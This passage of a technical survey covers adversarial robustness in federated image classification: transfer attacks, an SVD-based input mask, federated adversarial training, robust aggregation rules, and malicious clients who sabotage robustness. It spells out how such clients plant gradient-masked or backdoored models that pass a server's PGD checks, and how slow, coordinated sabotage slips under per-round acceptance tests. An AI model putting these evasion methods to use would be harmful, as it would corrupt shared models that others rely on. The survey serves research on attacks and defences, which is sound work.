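Xiong and colleagues also measured the relationship on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. The further apart two clients' weights were, the less often the attack succeeded. The difference in class distributions had a Spearman correlation with the loss gap of over 0.4 on one dataset and over 0.5 on the other.

These correlations are moderate. A client's class mix partly predicts how well its attacks will transfer to another client, but much of the variation has other causes. Xiong and colleagues give a p-value of about zero, which probably overstates the certainty because the 45 pairs come from only ten clients. Each client appears in nine pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations.

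The correlation also made no practical difference to undefended models, whose accuracy under attack was below 1% on both IID and non-IID data. The loss gap can widen considerably while both losses stay high enough for both models to be wrong.

This differs sharply from the substitute attack, in which one client's data alone gave a transfer rate of 2.5%. The difference probably arises because the attacker here does not have to train a model from scratch. Its local model started the round with the same weights as the victim's and changed only slightly, much like the saved copies that Li and colleagues tested.

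### A defence that reweights singular values

Xiong and colleagues propose a defence that combines adversarial training with a filter on the input image. They adapted the filter from one that Liu, Hu and colleagues designed for centralised models (*Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution*, 2025).

The filter uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a strength called its singular value. Take a grey image of four pixels, with 0.9 and 0.7 in the top row and 0.7 and 0.9 in the bottom row. It is the sum of two patterns:

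- a uniform pattern with 0.5 everywhere, at strength 1.6
- a chequered pattern with 0.5 on one diagonal and −0.5 on the other, at strength 0.2

The first pattern contributes 0.8 to every pixel, and the second adds or subtracts 0.1. The defence multiplies each strength by a number from a mask and then puts the image back together. If the mask keeps the first pattern and halves the second, the pixels become 0.85 and 0.75, so the image keeps its overall brightness but loses half its contrast.

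A 32×32 image has 32 such patterns per colour channel. The client learns the mask together with the model's weights, by minimising the average of the loss on clean images and the loss on images it has perturbed with PGD, plus the FedProx penalty. Training should therefore weaken patterns that perturbations exploit and keep those that help with recognition. The published procedure averages the clients' weights but has no step for combining their masks, so each client presumably keeps its own.

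Xiong and colleagues connect the mask to their theorem by suggesting that it lowers G_max. This connection is doubtful because G_max is a gradient with respect to the model's weights, whereas an attack uses the gradient with respect to the image. A smaller G_max would also tighten the bound on the loss gap, and by their definition a smaller gap means better transfer. The evidence for the defence is therefore its test results, not the theorem.

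They tested it with four multi-step versions of FGSM, each using 100 steps and an L∞ limit of 8/255. The table shows the results for VMIFGSM, which adds momentum and averages gradients from nearby points so that its perturbations transfer better. WRN28 and VGG11 are standard image networks. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

| Data | Network | Undefended | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and mask |
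|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | VGG11 | 94.49 / under 1 | 93.53 / 81.57 | 92.62 / 83.26 |
| CIFAR-10, IID | WRN28 | 88.67 / under 1 | 85.97 / 80.57 | 86.40 / 83.93 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | VGG11 | 87.01 / under 1 | 86.14 / 47.52 | 83.56 / 52.58 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | WRN28 | 75.56 / under 1 | 74.50 / 47.47 | 77.49 / 56.73 |
| SVHN, IID | VGG11 | 97.78 / under 1 | 95.69 / 43.13 | 95.67 / 48.71 |
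| SVHN, IID | WRN28 | 96.50 / under 1 | 95.69 / 54.90 | 95.50 / 56.48 |
| SVHN, non-IID | VGG11 | 95.34 / under 1 | 93.56 / 27.64 | 94.05 / 28.95 |
| SVHN, non-IID | WRN28 | 92.45 / under 1 | 90.75 / 23.47 | 92.00 / 25.20 |

Most of the robustness comes from adversarial training. The mask adds 1.3 to 9.3 percentage points to robust accuracy, with the largest gain for WRN28 on non-IID CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy rises from 47.47% to 56.73%. In that setting, the mask adds 8.4 to 9.3 points against the other three attacks. It also raises clean accuracy there by 3 points over adversarial training alone, but lowers it by 2.6 points for VGG11 on the same data.

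The gains on SVHN with non-IID data are small and could be due to chance, since Xiong and colleagues report no repeated runs. They used 10 or 100 clients and Dirichlet parameters of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, but don't state which settings produced the tables, so it is hard to tell how severe the non-IID test was. They call the defence efficient but give no running times, although it has to generate adversarial images during training and decompose every image the model sees.

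A more serious limitation is that all the test images came from the attacker's own local model, and none from a direct attack on the defended victim. When Li and colleagues ran white-box PGD on a federated ResNet50 with adversarial training, at the same limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81% to 39%. The figures above 80% in the table are for different networks, but a direct attack would probably lower them a lot too.

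An attacker could also adapt to the mask. The mask is a fixed set of multipliers once training ends, and a participating client runs the same software and has its own mask. The client could include the decomposition and the mask in its substitute model, so that PGD puts the perturbation into patterns the mask lets through. *Robust Feature Inference* (2023) tested a related defence, which restricts a trained model to its most robust internal features, against both transferred and adaptive attacks. The mask has not been tested against adaptive attacks, so its extra points are evidence of robustness only against attackers who don't know about it.

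## Federated adversarial training and clients who sabotage it

Most of the robustness that Xiong and colleagues measured came from adversarial training, in which each client trains on images it has attacked itself. This method requires far more computation than ordinary training and depends on clients doing it honestly.

The aim is to find weights w that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

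minimise over w: Σₖ (nₖ / n) · avgₖ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y) ]

Here avgₖ is the average over client k's examples, and nₖ / n is the client's share of the data, as in FedAvg. The inner maximum is an evasion attack, which clients approximate with PGD, and the outer minimum is ordinary training.

### One client's minibatch

Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were the first to combine adversarial training with federated learning, and Kumar and colleagues later used their method as a baseline against M-SimBA. In the experiment on MNIST, each client did the following in every round:

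1. Take the current global model and a minibatch of 64 of its own images.
2. Attack 32 of the images with 40 steps of PGD, using a step size of 0.01 and an L∞ limit of 0.3.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights over all 64 images, with their correct labels.
4. Update the weights once and send the change to the server.

The server averages the clients' model changes as usual. The attacked images stay with the client, so the method sends no more data than ordinary federated learning. Because half the images are unaltered, training minimises an even mix of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss.

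### What the extra passes cost

Ordinary training runs each image through the network once forwards and once backwards. Every PGD step adds another forward and backward pass for each attacked image. If a client attacks a share r of its images with s steps each, its computing grows by a factor of about

1 + r · s

With half the images attacked, this is a factor of 21 for the 40 steps on MNIST and 6 for the 10 steps that Zizzo and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The true factor is somewhat lower, because an attack step does not require the gradient for the weights.

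Clients can save time by reusing perturbations. In *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2023), clients perturbed half their data with ten PGD steps but computed new perturbations only every ten rounds. If each round is one pass over the data, this lowers the computation from 6 times that of standard training to about 1.5 times. However, most of the training then uses perturbations computed on an out-of-date model.

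Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time on small devices. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *FedProphet* that adversarial training benefits from a large network. On CIFAR-10, switching from a small network to one that needed five times as much memory raised clean accuracy from 66.57% to 79.74% and robust accuracy from 54.33% to 56.76%. On Caltech-256, a harder set of photographs, clean accuracy rose from 25.64% to 46.56% and robust accuracy from 13.49% to 19.76%.

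A device that cannot hold the whole network in memory has to move parts of it to and from storage at every PGD step. Tang and colleagues instead split the network into modules that clients train one after another. This used 80% less memory and made training up to 10.8 times faster, with nearly the same accuracy.

Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, timed adversarial training of a large image network with about 300 million weights. One pass over a client's data took 12.5 minutes on a high-end graphics card and 40 minutes on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in self-driving cars. Their method, which freezes most of the network and trains small added matrices, cut the time on the Orin to 23 minutes, the memory from 11.4 to 5.4 gigabytes, and the upload time from 48 seconds to about one second.

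### How close it came to centralised training

Zizzo and colleagues divided three datasets equally among 51 clients, all of whom took part in every round. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothes. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | L∞ limit | PGD steps | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 | 99.15 / 92.76 | 99.09 / 90.92 |
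| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 | 89.33 / 80.35 | 88.67 / 69.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 | 75.20 / 38.58 | 70.29 / 35.59 |

Federated training lowered robust accuracy by 2 to 3 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by 11 on Fashion-MNIST. But the setting was close to centralised training. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, clients sent their updates after a single minibatch, so their models had little chance to drift apart. The Fashion-MNIST attack was also rather weak. Its 15 steps of 0.01 add up to the 0.15 limit, so unless the attack started from a random point, a pixel could reach that limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

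FE-MNIST, a federated dataset of handwritten letters and digits, was a harder test. It has 3,500 clients, each with one person's handwriting. Only three took part in each of the 2,500 rounds, so the average client trained about twice. When clients attacked half or all of their images from the start, training was unstable and did not converge.

Federated adversarial training worked when clients generated adversarial examples from only 10% of their images for the first 200 rounds and from a larger share after that. Waiting until round 400 to raise the share slowed training considerably.

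| Training on FE-MNIST | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated, no defence | 82.61% | 0.0% |
| Federated, 50% attacked after round 200 | 74.81% | 27.68% |
| Federated, 80% attacked after round 200 | 72.28% | 33.69% |
| Centralised adversarial training | 82.11% | 37.21% |

Zizzo and colleagues describe the robustness as comparable to centralised training, but the best federated model was nearly ten points less accurate on unaltered images. Training it also took about 31 times as much computing as undefended training, by the formula above. A stronger attack, with 100 PGD steps and 40 random restarts, lowered the robust accuracy of all the FE-MNIST models by a further 10–20%, and the researchers had not found out why. If those are percentage points, the best federated model's robust accuracy fell to only 14–24%.

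Tuning is itself a practical problem. A company with all the data in one place can try many schedules, but a federated server would need its clients to repeat the training for each one. Methods for handling differences between clients' data add more settings to tune.

### Combining rules that resist bad updates

Under FedAvg, a single client can move the global model arbitrarily far by sending an extreme update. Robust aggregation rules limit this influence. They must tolerate Byzantine clients, which may send any update.

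Suppose three honest clients propose 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 for one weight, and two malicious clients both propose 9. The average is 4.2, but the median is 1.2, which is within the honest range. If the malicious clients both propose 0.8 instead, they don't stand out, and the median becomes 0.8, which is just as far from the honest median of 1.0. Small shifts in the same direction every round can add up to a large one.

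Zizzo and colleagues tested three rules for n clients of whom up to f may be malicious:

- Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses only the update with the lowest total.
- Trimmed mean treats each weight separately and averages the n − 2f values nearest the median. Other versions discard a fixed share of the highest and lowest values.
- Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f updates, then combines them with a trimmed mean.

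The tests used 51 clients and the largest number of malicious clients each rule is designed to withstand. Against trimmed mean and Bulyan, these clients tried to stop the model from learning properly by sending slightly wrong updates that stayed within the normal spread. Each accuracy cell again gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Rule | Malicious clients | MNIST, no sabotage | MNIST, sabotage | Fashion-MNIST, no sabotage | Fashion-MNIST, sabotage |
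|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 24 | 99.03 / 92.82 | 93.98 / 46.20 | 85.07 / 69.07 | 70.02 / 50.54 |
| Bulyan | 12 | 99.06 / 92.71 | 96.57 / 79.01 | 88.94 / 69.97 | 78.09 / 60.09 |

On MNIST, sabotage against trimmed mean lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and robust accuracy by 47 points, so a server that checked only clean accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The results under sabotage understate the damage, because they come from the point in training when robust accuracy was highest. With trimmed mean on MNIST, robust accuracy fell below 46% soon after that point.

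Zizzo and colleagues conclude that only Bulyan gave meaningful protection. However, they tested Bulyan against half as many malicious clients as trimmed mean, because it is designed to work only when up to about a quarter of clients are malicious, so the experiment doesn't show which rule is better against the same number of malicious clients.

Byzantine-robust aggregation rules can also reduce adversarial robustness when every client is honest. With no sabotage, Krum lowered robust accuracy on MNIST from 90.92% to 81.82%, probably because it discards the updates from 50 of the 51 clients. *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2022) cites a study by Lee that also found that Byzantine defences substantially harmed adversarial robustness.

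### A model that only looked robust

Krum selects one client's update and applies it unchanged, so a malicious client whose update is selected controls the next global model. Zizzo and colleagues used this to install a model that appeared robust but was not.

Gradient masking can keep PGD from finding harmful perturbations without removing them. If a model's probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, PGD makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the masking can rescale the model's outputs to recover the gradient, or compute the perturbation on another model and transfer it.

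| Accuracy of the sabotaged model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 88.42% | 77.33% |
| Standard PGD, as the server would test it | 81.99% | 67.41% |
| Perturbations transferred from another model | 12.64% | 33.74% |
| PGD with rescaled outputs | 0.29% | 4.19% |

Under standard PGD, the sabotaged MNIST model looked as robust as the model Krum produced with honest clients, but its clean accuracy was 9 points lower, which might have raised suspicion. The same attack failed against trimmed mean and Bulyan because it needs precise weights, and averaging with other clients' updates altered them. A server can partly protect itself by testing each model with transferred perturbations as well as PGD.

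### Removing robustness while keeping accuracy

Kim and colleagues studied a more direct form of sabotage, which they call Adversarial Robustness Unhardening. Malicious clients pull the global model towards one that works well on ordinary images but has no robustness, so that later evasion attacks succeed. Unlike a backdoor, the attack makes the model vulnerable to evasion in general.

In the original experiments, 40 clients trained a CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training, and it reached 78.1% clean and 66.2% robust accuracy. One malicious client that already had a non-robust model then cut robust accuracy to 16.0%. Clean accuracy rose to 84.0%, because adversarial training no longer reduced it.

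Few attackers would already have a suitable model, but five malicious clients (12.5% of the total) could make one from the global model during training. This lowered robust accuracy to 6.8%. It also lowered clean accuracy to 66.7%, which a server with its own test images would detect.

Robust aggregation helped much more against these five clients when it used the median than when it used a trimmed mean. Robust accuracy stayed at 62.1% with the median but fell to 20.9% with the trimmed mean.

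In a later revision of the paper, the malicious clients spread the change over many rounds. Each update then differs less from the honest ones, and clean accuracy stays between 78% and 83%. Kim and colleagues also tried a hybrid defence, which uses the median for the five of the network's 21 layers where robust and non-robust models differ most, and a trimmed mean for the rest. Robust accuracy was about 43% before the sabotage. After 20 rounds, it was as follows.

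| Malicious clients | Values discarded at each end | Trimmed mean | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 40 | 5% | 1.1% | 7.8% |
| 5 of 40 | 10% | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 10 of 40 | 10% | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 of 40 | 20% | 12.1% | 23.7% |

The hybrid defence kept at best a little over half of the original robustness. The malicious clients moved the model more gradually in the second and fourth rows, so comparing the rows does not isolate the effect of trimming. In every row, the server also discarded fewer values at each end than there were malicious clients. With 40 clients, for example, 10% is four values.

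The median was much stronger, and robustness fell only slightly unless more than half of the clients were malicious. Kim and colleagues still prefer trimmed mean because they say the median requires the server to inspect individual updates, which can reveal private data. They treat trimmed mean, like FedAvg, as avoiding this. That is mistaken, because trimmed mean also has to sort the clients' values for every weight. Neither the median nor trimmed mean works if the server can see only the sum of the updates, so privacy is no reason to choose trimmed mean, the weaker of the two.

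A better argument against the median is that it can reduce robustness when honest clients have unequal computers. Kim and colleagues compared a system in which every client attacked 40% of its images with one in which only 15 of the 40 clients had enough computing power to attack any. The total number of attacked images was about the same. Robust accuracy was 20% lower in the unequal system with the median, and 14% lower with a trimmed mean. The clients doing adversarial training were in the minority in that system, so a rule that favours the middle value could easily discard their contribution.

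Xiong and colleagues' objection to poisoning research also applies here, because an eighth of the clients is only five companies in a federation of 40 but a huge number of phones in a mobile app.

Qi and colleagues tested a smaller share of malicious clients, 5–15% of 15. Their system, which detects suspicious updates, withstood sabotage better than an earlier system combined with the median or a trimmed mean. Their system was also more robust even without sabotage, so part of the advantage may come from the underlying training. The malicious clients used wrong labels and a general poisoning attack, not Unhardening, so the result does not show whether the detection would catch clients who target robustness.

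### Certifying each update

Robust aggregation fails if malicious clients make up a large enough share of a single round. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) points out that this can happen by chance when the server draws a few clients from a large pool. In the paper's experiments, 175 of 500 clients were malicious and five took part in each round. The median can withstand two malicious clients out of five, but a random draw contains three or more about 23% of the time. With only 25 malicious clients in the pool, a malicious majority would still occur about once in 1,000 rounds.

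In one proposed defense, the server checks every new global model on its own images before accepting it. The server measures clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD, and also tries to certify some of the images by proving that no perturbation within a given limit can change the model's answer. Gradient masking can keep PGD from finding a perturbation that changes the answer, but it can't make the server certify an image for which one exists within the limit.

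The proof follows all permitted versions of an image through the network at once. Suppose two inputs, a and b, can each lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, and a layer computes 2a + b and a − b. The first result ranges from 0 to 1.5 and the second from −0.5 to 0.5, but they cannot both be at their maximum, because 2a + b reaches 1.5 only when a = b = 0.5, and then a − b is 0. The method uses shapes called zonotopes, which keep track of how the results depend on each other. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final shape, the image is certified.

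The method has to approximate at later layers, so the shape grows to include results that no real image could produce. A failed proof therefore does not mean the image is vulnerable. The server also records the certified loss, an upper limit on how far any wrong class could outscore the right one. It accepts the new model if every accuracy is at least 90% of its value in the previous round and the average certified loss has changed by no more than 10%. Otherwise it skips the round.

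The table compares an honest model with two sabotaged ones. The backdoored models respond to a faint stripe pattern that fits within the perturbation budget. Certification used an L∞ limit of 0.1 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10, well below the limits of 0.25 and 8/255 used in training.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Certified loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
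| MNIST | Honest | 98.78% | 92.03% | 91.4% | 0.15 |
| MNIST | Gradient-masked | 97.23% | 95.22% | 0.0% | 8,500 |
| MNIST | Backdoored | 98.81% | 94.10% | 0.0% | 50.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | Honest | 72.71% | 40.24% | 60.0% | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient-masked | 78.35% | 44.17% | 0.0% | 2,100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoored | 74.70% | 32.47% | 41.0% | 1.14 |

Both gradient-masked models had higher accuracy under PGD than the honest ones, but certification exposed them immediately. Certification was less necessary for the backdoored CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy under PGD had fallen enough to fail the 90% rule. At the full training budget, even the honest models had a certified accuracy of zero. The method can therefore flag suspicious changes, but it does not guarantee that the accepted model is robust.

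Zizzo and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who knew exactly which images the server would certify. On MNIST, the attacker could match the expected certified loss on a small set of images, but with 500 images, half the number the server used, it had found no solution after 72 hours. As the set grew, the attacker's model also became more robust, which defeated the purpose of the attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack never produced a working model. These results cover only one attack on small networks, and Zizzo and colleagues note that larger models might be able to match the expected loss while remaining vulnerable.

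The server needs suitable images of its own, which it may not have if, for instance, the data are medical records. Certifying one complex image can take a few seconds, so even the 100 images used for CIFAR-10 could add several minutes to every round.

Slow sabotage is a more serious gap. Zizzo and colleagues assume that attackers cannot coordinate over several rounds, but attackers in the later version of Unhardening do. A model that loses 10% of its robust accuracy in every round passes that part of the check each time, yet keeps only 12% of its original robust accuracy after 20 rounds. Comparing each model with the best earlier one instead of the previous one would catch this decline, at least for losses that PGD can measure. Nobody seems to have tried that change, or tested the certification defence independently since 2021.

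## Adversarial training when clients hold different classes

Federated adversarial training can fail even when every client is honest, because the models of clients that hold different classes drift apart. This drift also harms ordinary federated learning, but it reduces robust accuracy more than clean accuracy.

### Why robust accuracy falls further

Suppose one client has mostly photographs of trucks and ships, and another has mostly cats and dogs. When the first client runs PGD on a truck, the attack usually pushes the prediction towards "ship", because local training has lowered the scores of the classes that client rarely has. The first client's model therefore learns to recognise trucks altered to pass as ships, and the second client's model learns the same for cats and dogs. Neither model is trained on many trucks altered to pass as cats, so an attacker can use such perturbations against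 the global model.

Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which each client attacks a model already biased towards its own classes, and training on the resulting images strengthens the bias. Ordinary training has no such loop because its images don't depend on the model.

Shah, Dube and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with five clients in *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning*. On CIFAR-10, each client held 92% of the images of two classes and 2% of the images of every other class. The attack used ten PGD steps, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. Each cell gives accuracy in percent with IID data, then with non-IID data.

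| Data and network | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network | 87 → 78.5 | 74.5 → 67 | 42 → 36 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-9 | 90 → 86 | 75 → 68.5 | 44 → 36 |
| EMNIST, small network | 86.5 → 82.5 | 84 → 84 | 72 → 58 |

When clients held different classes, robust accuracy fell by 14–19% of its IID value, while the clean accuracy of ordinarily trained models fell by 4–10%. Shah and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes the drop in clean accuracy larger, but only the VGG-9 results support that. On EMNIST, adversarially trained models lost no clean accuracy.

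One test of whether drift was the cause compared the internal representations of two clients' models after 50 local epochs (passes over a client's data). The representations were less alike after adversarial training than after ordinary training, especially in the layers near the output. Adversarial training also took about 800 rounds to converge, compared with 300 for ordinary training.

More extreme splits do more damage. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, with five clients and tested them against a seven-step PGD attack at 8/255. These are the results for a small transformer.

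| Classes per client | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten (IID) | 97.35% | 82.73% | 35.57% |
| Four | 96.05% | 75.18% | 29.62% |
| Two | 83.52% | 58.51% | 10.83% |

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy more as the skew increases. The drop was 14.6 points with IID data and 25 points with two classes per client, where the gain in robustness was much smaller.

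In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, plain adversarial training also gave much less robustness with non-IID data than with IID data. However, clients trained for three local epochs per round in the non-IID experiments and one in the IID experiments. Longer local training increases drift, so uneven data may not be the only cause of the difference.

### FedDynAT: fewer local epochs as training goes on

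The early remedies, published between 2021 and 2024, are no longer current, but newer methods reuse several of their ideas. One of them, FedDynAT, by Shah and colleagues, changes the number of local epochs clients train for between rounds. Training with one local epoch per round was slow but reached the highest robust accuracy. With more epochs, robust accuracy rose quickly at first and then fell as the local models drifted apart.

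FedDynAT therefore starts with many local epochs and reduces the number over time:

Eₜ = E₀ · γ^⌊t/F⌋, rounded to a whole number

Eₜ is the number of local epochs in round t, E₀ is the starting number, γ is the decay factor and F is the number of rounds between reductions. With E₀ = 50, γ = 0.5 and F = 5, clients train for 50 epochs in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on. The method also adds a penalty, taken from the earlier algorithm FedCurv, that discourages each client from changing the weights that matter most to other clients' models. Clients must also send an importance value for every weight, which roughly doubles the upload.

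With five clients and 50 rounds on CIFAR-10, FedDynAT reached 66.6% clean and 35.3% robust accuracy, compared with 67.1% and 27.8% for plain federated adversarial training. Without the FedCurv penalty, robust accuracy was still 34.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from the schedule. The comparison may overstate FedDynAT's advantage, because Shah and colleagues reported plain adversarial training at the number of local epochs that gave the best clean accuracy, which may not be the number that gives the best robust accuracy.

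With 100 rounds, the advantage in robust accuracy shrank to 0.9 points. With 800 rounds of one epoch each, plain adversarial training reached 67.5% and 36%, slightly better than FedDynAT after 100 rounds. FedDynAT therefore mainly saves communication. It does not necessarily require more computing, since the schedule above totals about 575 local epochs over 100 rounds, compared with 800 for plain adversarial training. Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that FedDynAT cannot help where clients already train for only one epoch per round.

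### CalFAT: correcting for class frequencies

FedDynAT limits how far a biased client can drift, whereas *CalFAT* (2022) tries to remove the bias. Suppose 90% of a client's images are trucks and 10% are cats. If an image could equally be either, the best prediction from the client's data is "truck", with 90% confidence. This is right for that client but wrong for the global model, and a client with the opposite mix will learn to favor cats.

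CalFAT calibrates the model's raw scores, called logits, by the client's class frequencies. The usual form of this correction replaces the ordinary loss with

ℓ = −log( π_y · e^{z_y} / Σ_c π_c · e^{z_c} )

where z_c is the logit for class c, π_c is that class's share of the client's data and y is the correct label. For the ambiguous image, the factors π already favour "truck" by nine to one, so the logits can stay equal. With the ordinary loss, training would push the truck logit about 2.2 above the cat logit, because e^{2.2} ≈ 9. The global model leaves out the factors at test time. If the client also crafts its attacks with the corrected loss, its class mix biases them less.

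The correction needs only the client's own class counts, so no images leave the device and communication doesn't increase. But a client with no cat images still learns nothing about what cats look like, and it needs a small positive π for that class to keep the logarithm defined. The correction also assumes that clients differ in their class mix and not, for example, in the cameras they use.

Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, report that CalFAT had a clean accuracy of 64.69% and a robust accuracy of 35.02% on CIFAR-10. The test used five clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 and FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy under PGD would probably be lower.

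### SFAT: giving less weight to clients with high adversarial loss

Another approach leaves local training unchanged and changes how the server averages the clients' models. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) introduced slack federated adversarial training (SFAT). SFAT is based on the idea that the inner maximisation, in which each client searches for its worst-case perturbations, increases the differences between clients. It relaxes this maximisation when the server combines the models.

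The server ranks clients by their adversarial loss and gives those with the lowest losses more weight:

weight of client k ∝ (1 + α) · nₖ for the low-loss clients, and (1 − α) · nₖ for the rest

Here nₖ is the number of images client k has, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. For example, if five clients have equal amounts of data, two are in the low-loss group and α = 0.2, those two get 25% of the weight each and the other three get 16.7% each. Without the correction, each client would get 20%.

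In the experiments, SFAT had higher clean and robust accuracy than the reverse rule, which gives more weight to the clients with the highest losses, whose models are the least robust. However, a client may have a high loss because it holds rare or difficult classes, and reducing its weight could leave the global model weakest on those classes. Average accuracy over a balanced test set can hide this weakness, so a fair test would also report robust accuracy for each class.

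### Clients that cannot afford adversarial training

If phones with slow processors skip adversarial training, the global model gets less practice with attacks on whatever classes their owners photograph. FedRBN, by Hong and colleagues, addresses this by passing robustness from strong clients to weak ones through batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each internal value z of the network:

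z′ = a · (z − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that value over the training images, and a and b are learned. Attacked images produce different internal values from clean ones, so a network that has only seen clean images rescales attacked ones wrongly. A client that trains adversarially can measure μ and σ on attacked images, and a weaker client can adopt these statistics without running PGD itself. They amount to a few numbers per channel, so sending them costs little.

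Aldahdooh and colleagues note that the server has to see individual clients' parameters, which weakens privacy because it rules out secure aggregation, a technique that reveals only the sum of the updates. Statistics borrowed from one client may also fit another badly if their images look very different.

A more recent experiment suggests that not every client has to train adversarially, even without such a transfer. In *RobQFL*, El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues (2025) simulated 15 clients training a small quantum model on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. When 20–50% of the clients used adversarial training, accuracy under attacks of up to 0.1 rose by about 15 points, and clean accuracy fell by less than two. Robustness halved when the data were sorted so that most clients held images almost entirely from one class. The model used only four simulated qubits, and the images were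 8×8 pixels from three classes, so these numbers may not hold for ordinary image networks.

FedProphet (Tang et al., 2024) trains a network module by module to save memory, which lets weak clients take part directly. Each module has a small temporary classifier attached while it trains. A client with little memory trains one module at a time, while a stronger one can train several together.

Dividing the model this way can make it less robust, because a small change to the image can grow as it passes through the first module, and the second must withstand the larger change. FedProphet therefore also trains later modules on perturbed versions of the previous module's outputs, and the server adjusts the size of these perturbations during training. A regularisation term limits how sensitive each module is. The method removes a reason for excluding weak clients, but it does not correct the bias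 caused by clients holding different classes.

### Sharing a small IID dataset

The most direct remedy is to make the clients' data less uneven. Zhao and colleagues proposed this for ordinary federated learning in 2018, and Dang and colleagues applied it to adversarial training in December 2025. Dang's group put a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training set, 1,000 images per class, into a common pool and divided the rest so that each client had only one or two classes. Each client then received a random part of the pool and trained adversarially on it along with its own images.

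With five clients, two classes per client and 50 rounds, accuracy changed as follows.

| Part of the pool each client received | Shared images per client | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (FGSM, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.67% | 24.54% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 62.40% | 50.92% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 70.09% | 54.79% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 75.29% | 51.51% |
| 90% | 9,000 | 73.31% | 56.64% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 73.77% | 56.16% |

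Most of the gain came from the first 1,000 shared images, which each client added to 8,000 of its own. Beyond 40%, robust accuracy varied by a few points without a clear trend.

The benefit of sharing depends heavily on how accurate the model is without it. With ten clients and 100 rounds, the two-class model without sharing already had 57.82% clean and 54% robust accuracy. Sharing half the pool raised these to 85.04% and 63.97%, a gain in robust accuracy of 10 points instead of about 30. But each client then had 5,000 shared images and only 4,000 of its own. Dang and colleagues do not compare the result with a model trained on the pool alone, so it is unclear how much the private data contributed.

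Their measure of robustness is also weak. Before testing, they added random noise to the images with a standard deviation of 0.1, roughly three times the attack's perturbation limit on the usual 0–1 scale. The noise disrupts the perturbation, and the attack did not account for this. An attacker who knew about the noise could average the gradient over many noisy copies of an image to find a perturbation that works despite it.

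Some of the other results are not reliable measures of robustness. With ten IID clients, the model classified 66.23% of clean images correctly, 51.51% under FGSM and 77% under PGD. A working PGD attack should not raise accuracy above the clean level, and with the same perturbation limit it should lower accuracy more than FGSM does. The PGD figures are all whole percentages, so they may come from a small sample of images.

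Dang and colleagues report that their method beat CalFAT on both clean and robust accuracy. They give its robust accuracy as 50.17% in the text and 54.66% in a table. The lower figure is probably right, because it matches their stated improvement of 43.3% over CalFAT's 35.02%. With either figure, the comparison is uneven because CalFAT's clients share no images, so it shows that extra balanced data helps but not that the training algorithm is better.

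### What sharing costs in privacy

Dang and colleagues do not measure the loss of privacy, which depends on where the pool comes from. In their experiments, the pool was part of the public dataset, but they also describe the method as requiring clients to share some of their own data. In that case, a pool of the size they used would expose a fifth of all the training images to the other participants. If every client received the same 10% of the pool, the group would have to share only 1,000 images, or 2% of the training set, to get most of the benefit. Even then, hospitals would have to give patients' scans to other institutions, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

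The pool also helps an evasion attacker. A full pool gives a single dishonest client 10,000 images, enough to train a substitute model like the one that required 20 clients' data in Li and colleagues' experiments. Adversarial training should make the target harder to fool, but nobody seems to have tested how much harder when the attacker has the pool.

Using public images avoids the privacy problem if suitable ones exist. Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tried this with the EFAT method in *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data*. The server gave each client part of a public dataset. The clients attacked these images using their own models and exchanged the results, so each client trained on perturbations from several models. No private images left the clients, although the perturbations reveal something about the model that produced them.

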